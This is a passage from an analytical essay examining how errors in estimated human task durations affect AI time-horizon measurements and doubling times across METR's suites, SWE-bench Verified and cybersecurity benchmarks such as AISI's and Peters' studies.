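| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | about 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic with a shared slope | about 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | about 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The adjustment brings the results for the full suite much closer together. It has little effect on the shared-slope version, probably because noise can't flatten one model's curve in that version without flattening all the others. The shared-slope version also made the best predictions for task families that METR had held back from the fit. Its unadjusted horizon of about 8.4 hours is therefore a good reason to doubt the 12-hour figure, even for someone who doesn't trust SIMEX.

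All of the full-suite figures are within the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because so many of the long tasks had "guesstimated" durations. The interval doesn't account for errors in those durations.

### Effects on the 80% horizon

METR thought correcting for noise should raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 50%. With the standard curve, the correction raised Opus 4.6's horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

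Using a model that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, Moss estimated that the best systems had an 80% horizon of roughly 6 minutes for a randomly chosen task, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Unusually hard tasks pulled the average success rate down. Moss treated the human durations as exact, and acknowledged that this made the uncertainty ranges too narrow and could be "a big deal".

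Barry suspected that the estimated tasks explained part of the difference. If a task takes eight hours but was estimated at two, AI models will fail it more often than a typical two-hour task, and Moss's analysis would count it as an unusually hard two-hour task. Errors in the estimates would then look like real differences in difficulty and lower the 80% horizon. Barry had built a similar model that treated estimated and measured tasks separately, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

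Errors in the estimates probably don't explain the whole difference. Moss found that a sizable share of tasks were as hard for models as typical tasks 22 times as long. With a log standard deviation of 1.05, an estimate would be off by a factor of 22 or more, in either direction, only about once in 300 cases. Unless the errors are much larger than METR found, most of those tasks must be hard for models for some other reason.

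Barry was surprised that critics of the time-horizon work hadn't paid more attention to its use of estimated task durations. This seemed to be one of the work's most straightforward limitations, and one that would matter more as tasks got longer and harder to baseline.

### Effects on the doubling time

METR's correction for Opus 4.6 is consistent with ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, in which allowing for uncertainty in the durations changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Going from GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes to Opus 4.6's original 12 hours takes about 7.5 doublings. Reducing the 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes removes about two thirds of a doubling, which makes the doubling time between the two models just under 10% longer if GPT-4's horizon stays the same.

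The same correction matters more over a shorter period, which was Cunningham's worry. The estimated 50% horizon doubled only about 3.6 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, in early 2025) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours, a year later). Removing two thirds of a doubling lengthens the doubling time by more than 20%, from a little under three and a half months to about four. METR found no substantial effect of noise on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so there would be little or no correction at the start of the period to offset the one at the end.

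ErnestScribbler also identified a bias that the public data can't rule out. If stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, the measured durations of those tasks would be too short compared with the easy ones. Models' progress would then look slower than it was, and the doubling time could change. A correct estimate for a hard task would also look too long compared with the baseline time of an unusually capable person. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

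## Estimated durations in METR's November 2026 task suite

In November 2026 METR added a second suite of tasks, TH2, to extend its scale past the point where the first suite had stopped working. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, reporting a doubling time of 3.6 months and a separate capability index called the MCI. METR added more open-ended work and estimated that the new tasks take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review.

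METR's old suite soon had few tasks near the limits of what models could do. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and within two months Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis began to affect the estimates. When METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' changed less.

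Longer tasks fix that problem, but they are also the hardest for METR to time. At the hourly rate Kwa and colleagues used, four attempts at a 100-hour task would cost about $57,000.

Most tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 had estimated durations, but news coverage can leave this out. Newsroom America describes METR's tasks as ones that people had also completed, with each task's difficulty set by how long they took. That is true only of the tasks with measured durations.

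### How wrong could a 100-hour estimate be?

Suppose a researcher estimates that a task takes 100 hours, with the same error that METR found in its earlier estimates (about 80% were within a factor of 4). As with the 24-hour example, the best guess at the true duration depends on the collection the task came from.

With the same spread as before, the best guess would be about 22 hours if the collection's true durations centered on one hour, and about 35 hours if they centered on four. If a suite written to contain long tasks had durations centered on 50 hours, the best guess would be 80 hours, so most of the expected overestimate would disappear.

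This is a reason not to apply the earlier correction mechanically to a new suite. A two-week estimate for a task written to take two weeks may need a different correction from an estimate for the task that looked longest in a mostly short set.

But the correction requires knowing where the true durations center. If task authors consistently think that 25-hour projects take 100 hours, a suite that appears to center on 100 hours actually centers on 25. Comparing the estimates with each other wouldn't reveal this error. For a suite of deliberately long tasks, bias may therefore be a bigger concern than noise, and detecting it requires timed work on at least some of the tasks.

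The factor of 4 may also be optimistic here, because METR's limit on paid time kept it from checking how accurately researchers estimate the duration of work that takes weeks.

### Open-ended tasks need a quality bar

Some of the new evaluations raise another difficulty, because the work has no obvious end. In one, models designed AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

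A person might take a day to design a rough evaluation and a month to design a good one, so the task has no definite duration until someone decides how good the design must be. METR avoided this problem in RE-Bench by fixing the time in advance. A researcher who estimates the duration has to imagine both how good the finished work should be and how long a person would need to produce it. Two researchers could agree about how fast people work and still give very different estimates because they had different standards in mind.

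METR can also report such results without using durations. It describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". (If the bar is set below usefulness, it's possible that none of the designs are useful.) Errors in human times can't affect this comparison, but it doesn't give a rate of progress, because the change can't be expressed as a number of doublings. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

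### What the 3.6-month doubling time owes to the estimates

A model that succeeds at tasks its predecessor failed has improved, whatever durations METR lists for those tasks. The estimated durations affect how large the improvement looks in hours, and therefore how fast horizons seem to double. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the fit that produces the horizons doesn't use release dates, so the exponential trend isn't built into the method.

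A doubling time of 3.6 months means about 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold increase, each year. The table shows what the real doubling time would be if the task durations used to calculate the newest models' horizons were further off than those used for the oldest models.

| Durations behind the newest horizons, relative to those behind the oldest | Real doubling time, trend over one year | Real doubling time, trend over two years |
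|---|---|---|
| Half as long as they should be | 2.8 months | 3.1 months |
| Equally accurate | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 1.5 times too long | 4.4 months | 3.9 months |
| Twice too long | 5.1 months | 4.2 months |
| Four times too long | 9.0 months | 5.1 months |

Even in the worst row, horizons more than double every year, so it would take a much larger error to make the growth disappear. Conclusions about whether growth has sped up are more sensitive to error. Time Horizon 1.1 reported a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, or about 4.3 months. Over one year, a doubling time of 3.6 months instead would raise the final horizon by a factor of less than 1.5. A modest bias shared across the long estimates would be enough to produce an apparent acceleration of this size, or to hide a real one if the bias ran the other way.

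If the new figure is as robust as ErnestScribbler found the doubling time to be, the real value is between about 3.2 and 4.0 months. But a reanalysis of public data can't measure a bias that grows with task length unless people have timed some of the long tasks.

The doubling time alone also doesn't determine the length of the time horizon. Two and a half doublings over nine months would give 68 hours starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, or 43 hours starting from the 7 hours 38 minutes that METR got after adjusting for noise. Both exceed the 16 hours at which METR considered the old suite unreliable, so an estimate that long would depend largely on the new tasks.

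### Joining two suites

Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon for a model on a particular collection of tasks. Adding longer and more open-ended tasks changes the collection, so a model could get a different horizon even if every duration in both suites were exact.

Running the same models on both suites is one way to check for a jump. When METR (2026) moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

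Old models aren't very informative about much longer tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has a predicted 1% chance of completing a 100-hour task. If the task really takes 25 hours, the chance is about 4%. In either case, the model would most likely fail all six of six attempts, so the results wouldn't show that the estimated duration was four times too long.

A model with a 50-hour horizon has a 33% chance of completing a 100-hour task and a 67% chance of completing a 25-hour task, so its results depend heavily on which duration is right. But its horizon must be estimated from tasks of about that length, so an error shared by all their duration estimates would go unnoticed.

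### Looking for bad durations in the models' results

For a more detailed check, Nguyen and Fithian use the results of 26 AI models to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, then plot this difficulty against the task's human duration. They recommend publishing such plots with time horizons, particularly when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues' update includes an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

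In the Berkeley statisticians' analysis, a task's difficulty has three parts:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The function f is a smooth curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The family effect allows all tasks in a family to be harder or easier than f predicts from their durations, and the task effect does the same for a single task. The usual time-horizon formula has neither effect and uses a straight line for f.

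As the time tasks take people increases from 2 to 30 minutes, the tasks become only slightly harder for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steeply. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI ability improved steadily, horizons would grow quickly up to 30 minutes and then more slowly.

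Estimated durations could create a similar kink. If a suite's durations were accurate up to eight hours but researchers had estimated every longer task at twice its true length, a task that takes slightly more than eight hours would be listed at slightly more than 16. Tasks would barely get harder between eight and 16 hours on the plot, so a model's measured time horizon could double with little improvement in the model.

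So a flat stretch where estimates replace measurements would be a warning sign, but not proof. The 2-to-30-minute stretch is also flat, and METR has baselines for many tasks in that range, so the flatness there may well be real. An inflated duration could also be mistaken for a real difference in difficulty, as Barry suspected in Moss's analysis. The task effect would absorb the error, or the family effect would if a researcher had misjudged a whole family of tasks.

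### Measuring ability without human time

It is possible to measure models' progress without durations, using item-response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for tests. The basic version gives each model an ability a and each task a difficulty d, and works out both from the pattern of successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

If model A completes one task 73% of the time and another 27% of the time, its log odds of success are +1 and −1, so the second task is two units harder. If model B completes the second task half the time, its log odds on that task are 0, which puts B one unit above A. We can then predict that B should complete the first task 88% of the time, without knowing how long either task takes a person.

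The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses this approach to combine many benchmarks. In Nguyen and Fithian's view, the drawback is that the index is harder to interpret. Its units are arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. A three-unit gap between two models can't be converted into hours, and calling one model "twice as capable" as another has no meaning on this scale.

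An index like this is useful beside a time horizon because errors in duration can't affect it. If models' ability rose linearly through 2026 while their horizons bent upward as the long tasks began to affect them, errors in the durations would be an obvious possible explanation. If both bent upward, inflated estimates couldn't be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect because a flat stretch like the one from 2 to 30 minutes can bend the horizon trend even when all the durations are right.

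Any index, including the MCI, can be tested for this independence by doubling the listed durations of the longest tasks and recalculating the scores. If any model's score changes, the index still depends on human time, perhaps in how it weights tasks or scales their difficulty.

Forecasters often want an answer in hours, so they convert index scores into time horizons using models that have both measures. The results are then no longer independent of METR's durations, because the conversion relies on them, and errors in those durations also affect the results.

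### Comparison with work inside AI companies

A dispute that followed the update centers on such a conversion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used ECI scores to project METR-style horizons and compared them with OpenAI and Google data on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for matching models. For the best models as of September 1, 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

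Noise in the duration estimates can't explain the 33-fold gap, because removing it would raise the 80% horizons and widen the gap. A bias in the estimates could help explain it, but would have to be very large. Even if METR's long durations were all four times too long and the projections shrank in proportion, the gap would still be about eightfold.

Like any time horizon, the internal figures depend on estimates or measurements of how long tasks take humans. If the companies' staff underestimated these durations for their own tasks, the internal horizons would be too short. That might account for a factor of about two, but hardly for a factor of 33.

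Naam attributes the difference mainly to the messiness of real work, since benchmarks favor tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. OpenAI has likewise found that its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks Newsroom America describes as easier and more verifiable. Messiness is a more plausible explanation than the durations. Even a suite with perfectly accurate durations could therefore be a poor guide to how long a job a model can be trusted with at work.

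## SWE-bench Verified: annotators' time brackets and timed engineers

Every duration in SWE-bench Verified is an estimate, but METR has timed engineers on a few of the benchmark's tasks. This small comparison suggests that the size of the estimation error depends on the length of the task, a pattern that METR's summary figures for its own estimates can't show.

The benchmark has 500 issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets an issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests.

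### How developers labeled the issues

In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 issues from an older benchmark, SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the developers first had to pass a test based on 50 issues that OpenAI's engineers had labeled by hand. Three developers then judged each issue, mainly to find vague descriptions and unfair tests, and also estimated how long it would take to fix.

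OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked the developers annotating the tasks to imagine an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. They estimated how long this engineer would need to understand the problem, arrive at a solution and write the code by choosing one of four time brackets, each with an example.

The table also shows each bracket's share of the 1,699 issues, from *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), and the number of issues from each bracket in the final SWE-bench Verified set, from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results page. The last column shows the average number of lines changed in the original fixes, from Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025).

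| Bracket | Example in the instructions | Share of 1,699 | Final issues | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Adding some assertions to a function | 24.5% | 194 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs some thought | 53.3% | 261 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function, or editing several files | 19.4% | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | An obscure issue that needs a lot of research and over 100 changed lines | 2.8% | 3 | – |

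OpenAI kept as many of the issues labeled as taking over an hour as it could, but only 45 of about 380 (12%) passed the quality checks, compared with 32% of all issues. The benchmark therefore has very few tasks at the lengths where estimates are hardest to check.

For the quality questions, OpenAI used the harshest of the three developers' answers. For time, according to *SWE-smith* (2025), it used the label most developers chose, or the median if all three differed. This always gives the median, because a label chosen by two of the three developers is also the middle one. A single outlying estimate therefore never becomes the final label.

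OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a figure for how often the developers agreed about time. The closest evidence is from *SWE-bench Multimodal*, a related benchmark, for which three annotators sorted 100 issues into brackets of the same kind. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.78:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Here P is how often two annotators chose the same bracket, and C is how often they would do so by chance. Given how common each bracket was, C is about 0.35, so P is about 0.86.

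That is good agreement, but it doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because the annotators could all be wrong in the same direction. This was especially likely for OpenAI's developers, who had already studied the original fix and its tests when they estimated the time, and so had to imagine someone searching for an answer they knew. The examples in the instructions also drew attention to the size of the change, but an engineer can easily spend an hour finding out which five lines to change.

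### From brackets to minutes

Kwa and colleagues estimated each issue's duration as the geometric mean of its bracket's limits, which is 30, 120 and 480 minutes for the three longer brackets.

The shortest bracket is harder to convert, because a lower limit of zero would give a duration of zero. METR assigned it 3.9 minutes, which implies a lower limit of one minute, since √(1 × 15) is 3.87. A lower limit of five minutes would have given 8.7 minutes, more than doubling the durations of 39% of the benchmark. Both values are consistent with the labels, because the developers judged only that these issues would take less than 15 minutes.

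### METR's timed attempts

METR checked the labels by running seven baselines on six of the issues.

| Bracket | METR's duration | Baseline times | Average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 min | 8, 26, 67 and 84 min | 32.9 min |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 min | None | – |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 min | Two issues, both 2 to 3 hours | 131.6 min |
| Over 4 hours | 480 min | None | – |

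(Kwa and colleagues give only six times for the seven baselines. The other may have been a failure or a second attempt at the same issue.)

The four attempts at the short issues took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. That is more than eight times the duration METR had assigned, a base-2 log error of about −3.1. Only the eight-minute attempt fell within the developers' bracket. The times for the two longer issues both fell within their brackets, and their average was 10% above METR's figure.

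Some of the overrun could be luck, because people's times vary so much. Even if all four short issues typically took 15 minutes, three or more of the four baseliners would take longer 31% of the time. But two of the four needed 67 minutes or more. Given how much METR later found single baselines to vary, only about one person in 36 would need that long for a 15-minute task, and two of four would do so in fewer than one in 200 such checks. At least some of the labels were almost certainly too short for these baseliners.

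The size of the error is much less certain. If the four times are a random sample from a log-normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the bracket's typical duration runs from 6 minutes to 3 hours. This interval narrowly excludes METR's 3.9 minutes and easily includes 12 minutes, which would agree with the labels.

Two longer issues are too few to show that long estimates are accurate. Two baselines can easily miss the typical time by a factor of three, so the true figure could be 45 minutes or 6.5 hours. METR also timed nobody on issues in the bracket from 15 minutes to an hour, which contains more than half of the benchmark. Brand and Denain cite METR's result as evidence that the labels are too optimistic, but caution that six issues, about 1% of the benchmark, are too few for strong conclusions.

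### Why the short issues took longer

The developers may have misjudged the work because they already knew the fix. Ordinary noise probably explains only a small part of the gap. In the earlier example of a collection centered on one hour, a task estimated at 3.9 minutes would typically take about 9.5 minutes rather than 33. Bias would have to explain the rest, although people in psychological experiments more often overestimate short tasks than underestimate them.

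Alternatively, the labels may have been right for the hypothetical engineer OpenAI described, who had already spent a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues describe the baseliners as lacking context. On METR's own repository issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so familiarity can make an eightfold difference.

Kwa and colleagues say the labels are meant to represent "high-context maintainer time", which assumes more familiarity with the codebase than the few hours in OpenAI's question. A constant multiple also fits the longer issues badly. If newcomers needed 8.5 times as long for everything, a 120-minute issue would take them 17 hours, but METR's baseliners finished their longer issues in two to three hours.

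A fixed overhead fits both brackets better. Suppose a newcomer needs an extra 29 minutes on every issue to find the relevant code, get it running and check the fix. The short issues would then take 33 minutes and the longer ones 149 minutes, fairly close to the measured 132. OpenAI's question covered understanding the problem, solving it and writing the code, but didn't mention setup or testing. The overhead can't be the same for every issue, though, because one baseliner finished in eight minutes.

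Overhead and familiarity are hard to separate because learning the code is a form of overhead, and the engineer OpenAI asked annotators to imagine had already done it. Together they seem the most likely main cause of the error, with the developers' knowledge of the fix shortening the labels further. METR could test this by giving some baseliners a few hours with the code before starting the clock and comparing their times with those of baseliners who haven't seen it. Six issues and one group of baseliners aren't enough to tell how much of the error each cause explains.

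### How errors on short tasks bend a trend

Overestimating long tasks makes progress look faster, as in the earlier discussion of METR's own suite. Underestimating short tasks has the same effect, because it also increases the apparent distance between short and long tasks. If L is the labeled duration and t is the true one, a simple version of this error is:

L = c × tᵃ

The constant *c* doesn't affect the doubling time, but the exponent *a* does. When a model's real horizon doubles, its horizon on the labeled scale grows by a factor of 2^*a*, so the measured doubling time is the real one divided by *a*.

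METR's baselines give a rough value for a. The shortest and one-to-four-hour brackets are 4.95 doublings apart on the labeled scale (3.9 to 120 minutes) but 2.0 doublings apart in measured time (32.9 to 131.6 minutes), so a is about 2.5. If the best models went from completing half of the shortest issues to completing half of the one-to-four-hour issues in a year, their horizon would seem to double every 2.4 months on the labeled scale, when it really doubled every six months.

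This may be what happened in METR's 2025 comparison. Kwa and colleagues calculated 50% horizons for the same six models on both sets of tasks:

| Model | METR's own tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 min | 5.9 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 min | 16.9 min |
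| o1 | 39.2 min | 51.2 min |

The weakest models had much shorter horizons on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's own tasks, while o1's was slightly longer. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, horizons grew sixfold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. METR's doubling time for 2024 models was 143 days on its own tasks and around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) presented the SWE-bench result as a robustness check. The task durations were collected independently, and the doubling time was even shorter than on METR's own tasks. The result is reasonable support for exponential growth, since horizons grew quickly on both sets of tasks. But the shorter doubling time is weak evidence that progress was faster than METR's own tasks suggested, and Kwa and colleagues suspected that the annotators' time labels had shortened it.

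With an exponent of 2.5, a doubling time of 70 days would really be about 175 days, so the error is more than enough to explain the difference. An exponent of 2 would be enough, which would require the shortest issues to typically take about 25 minutes instead of 33. The labels could therefore explain the whole difference even if METR's four baseliners were somewhat slow.

Progress may also look faster because later models saw more of the published fixes during training. The lowest horizons are especially uncertain because no issue has a duration below 3.9 minutes. Claude 3 Opus's 50-second horizon is therefore an extrapolation.

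METR used the labels again in its comparison of nine benchmarks, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and warned that the estimated trends are fairly sensitive to the distribution of task lengths. Other datasets have also drawn on the labels. The *SWE-smith* researchers trained a model on them to predict the difficulty of new tasks from the issue and its fix, so the model has the solution when it rates a task. It also learns the developers' errors along with their judgment.

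### A saturated benchmark

SWE-bench Verified can no longer measure the best models' time horizons. Scores are so high that Vals AI has stopped running it on new releases; Claude Opus 5 was at 97% on September 1, 2026. Success also no longer falls as labeled duration rises, so the success curve has no point where it crosses 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, resolved 73% of the issues in the shortest bracket, 48% in the next and 14% of those labeled one to four hours, while DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved 97%, 95% and 100%.

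OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had audited 138 issues that its o3 model didn't consistently solve and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In many cases, the tests rejected correct solutions. Claude Opus 5 fails only 15 issues in the whole benchmark, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Memorization may explain some of these passes, since OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue text for some tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

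The old time labels still affect how people interpret newer research. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass the benchmark's tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainers' approval. METR considered these horizons less stable because the benchmark covers a narrow range of durations.

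The lower horizon also falls in the range where the time labels are least reliable. If the labels overstate differences in working time as much as METR's six issues suggest, the sixfold difference between the two horizons would be only about twofold in real working time, though maintainers would still reject just as many solutions.

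## Cybersecurity task suites with expert-estimated durations

Time horizons for cybersecurity rely on estimated durations even more than METR's do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed experts on some of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Sean Peters, a software engineer, ran a self-funded study in 2025. He took the longest durations from competition records and estimated most of the others with a language model's help. In 2026 Lyptus Research, an AI safety organization, repeated and extended that study with ten security professionals.

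### AISI's narrow suite

AISI calculates time horizons from its "narrow cyber suite" of self-contained tasks that each test a specific skill. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on over a third of these tasks. Nearly two thirds of the suite may therefore have estimated durations, compared with 29% of METR's Time Horizon 1.1.

AISI warns that the estimates "could be over- or underestimates", but doesn't say which is more likely. If experts who hadn't seen the measured times also estimated the timed tasks, the average log error would show whether such estimates tend to be too long or too short, at least for tasks that someone has finished.

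Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI has few baselines for these six and acknowledges that other experts could be faster or slower than the ones it timed. Even independent errors don't average out well across so few tasks. If all six durations were estimates with errors as large as those METR found in its own estimates, their average would be off by more than a factor of 1.7 about one time in five. For the 26 long tasks in METR's suite with estimated durations, the corresponding factor is 1.3.

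The six tasks didn't matter much until 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in AISI's tests. A model at that level would usually fail an eight-hour task, so errors in the longest durations would hardly have changed the fit. In February 2026, AISI estimated that 80% horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That estimate probably depends much more on tasks that take a few minutes to a few hours than on the six.

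Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did far better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, even though AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens (short chunks of text) per task. If a model never fails, its success curve never falls, so the results can only put a rough minimum on its horizon, and that minimum depends on the durations of the longest tasks. If all six really take an expert four hours, the results show only that Mythos Preview can reliably do four-hour tasks.

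AISI's uncertainty ranges for these two models have very high upper limits, which is appropriate given how little the suite can measure about them. But like METR's intervals, the ranges come from resampling tasks and attempts, so they don't account for errors in the durations. AISI also recalculated the doubling time before Mythos Preview, leaving out one model at a time, and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is good evidence that no single model drives the trend, but every calculation used the same durations.

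AISI cites METR's results on software tasks as outside support, because AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from them. This support is weaker for long tasks than for short ones, because METR also estimated most of its long durations. If experts generally overestimate how long such tasks take, both doubling times are too short.

AISI's later results come from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through from start to finish. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had earlier excluded its ranges from the time-horizon calculation because it had only two. The December result is clear evidence of progress regardless of how long the range would take a person, but it can't be converted into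 a doubling time on its own.

### How Peters assigned durations

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Two consist of short terminal commands, and the other three of puzzles from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which contestants prove they have solved a security problem by submitting a hidden piece of text.

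| Benchmark | Tasks | Durations | Source of the durations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 sec | Some timed by hand, the rest estimated |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 sec to 4 min | Estimated with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 sec to 10 min | Estimated with AI help, using easier Cybench tasks for comparison |
| NYU CTF Bench | 50 | 2 min to 6 hours | Estimated with AI help, using Cybench tasks for comparison |
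| Cybench | 40 | 2 min to 25 hours | Competition first-solve times |

(Peters gives the shortest duration as half a second in one place and one second in another.)

For the AI-assisted estimates, Peters first estimated the durations of a few tasks, then had Claude 4 Opus estimate some more, reviewed its answers, and repeated the process until every task had an estimate. An error in the first few durations could easily spread through the whole benchmark. If those durations were half the true values, Claude would probably have underestimated the other tasks too, and its answers would have looked consistent with the examples.

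Reviewing the answers was also harder for the longer tasks. Peters, who doesn't work in security, reported relying more on AI as the tasks got longer and more complex. The durations of the longest, most complex tasks therefore got the least human checking, even though they most needed an expert's judgment.

*BRIDGE* (2026) includes a similar procedure for Cybench, in which a language model estimates how many minutes an experienced security researcher would need for a task. The prompt contains reference points, such as 5 to 10 hours for expert challenges. The first team to solve Cybench's hardest task took almost 25 hours. A model that stayed close to the reference points would give a much lower estimate for that task, whether or not 25 hours is the right figure. Human estimators face the same risk, since people are prone to anchoring, where even an arbitrary number pulls a later estimate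 toward it.

Peters had hoped to avoid most of the estimates by collecting submission times from competition websites, but most of the old sites were missing or inaccessible, and the benchmarks' authors didn't reply to requests for data.

### The first team to finish isn't a typical expert

A first-solve time records when the first team in a competition submitted the right answer. *LLM agents security duality* credits Cybench with proposing it as an objective measure of difficulty, and it has the advantage that nobody has to estimate it.

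 But the time that this 2026 survey describes belongs to the fastest team of all those that entered, not to a typical expert.

If solvers' times vary as much as those of METR's baseliners, with a log standard deviation of 0.78, the fastest of 10 solvers would typically be 3.3 times as fast as the average solver, the fastest of 100 about 7 times and the fastest of 1,000 about 12 times. *Cybench* (2024) reports that the best models of the time solved tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes. If the first team to solve an 11-minute task was the fastest of 100, an average solver would have needed about an hour and a quarter.

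METR's spread seems a reasonable guess for competition puzzles. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives solving times for five puzzles, and for four of them the standard deviation was about as large as the mean or larger. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, those four have log standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.0. On one puzzle, beginners averaged 3 hours and experts 37 minutes. However, the groups were small, and some apparently had only one person.

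First-solve times also distort the comparison between easy and hard tasks, at least under METR's rule of averaging only successful attempts. Suppose 1,000 teams solve an easy puzzle, typically in one hour, and five teams solve a hard one, typically in ten hours. The first-solve times would be about 5 minutes and 4 hours, so the hard puzzle would appear to take about 50 times as long as the easy one instead of ten times.

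Teamwork can also make first-solve times too short, because four people who work together for an hour put in four hours of work. But some first-solve times may be too long. If the clock starts when the competition opens, a team that spends three hours on other puzzles and then solves this one in an hour gets a first-solve time of four hours. A time of almost 25 hours probably includes work on other puzzles, and perhaps sleep.

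Peters thought teams' times were a useful proxy despite their limits. When a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that they were the fastest times, not typical ones, Peters replied, "Yes I agree," and added that the times had been "my primary anchor for other CTF estimates" and "could be a significant contributor" to the study's low horizons.

The best models in that study had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, a tenth of what METR had found for software tasks. The fastest of about 400 solvers would typically be ten times as fast as the average one, so the use of first-solve times could account for the whole difference. That would require the error to carry over almost fully from Cybench's 40 tasks to the shorter puzzles, whose durations Peters estimated by comparison with those tasks. Peters also suggested that security tasks may be harder for models because one wrong step can ruin an attempt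 without giving much feedback.

### Ten professionals and 291 tasks

In a plan for a follow-up with Jack Payne, Peters proposed paying a security expert to estimate task durations and reconciling the estimates with first-solve times where these existed. They also wanted to add two benchmarks, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, because competition puzzles had supplied all the long tasks in the first study.

Lyptus Research's study used both new benchmarks along with the original five. A Lyptus recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered professionals paid work on tasks matched to their skills and asked them to contribute real time data. Matching makes people more likely to finish a task, but it also shortens the measured time.

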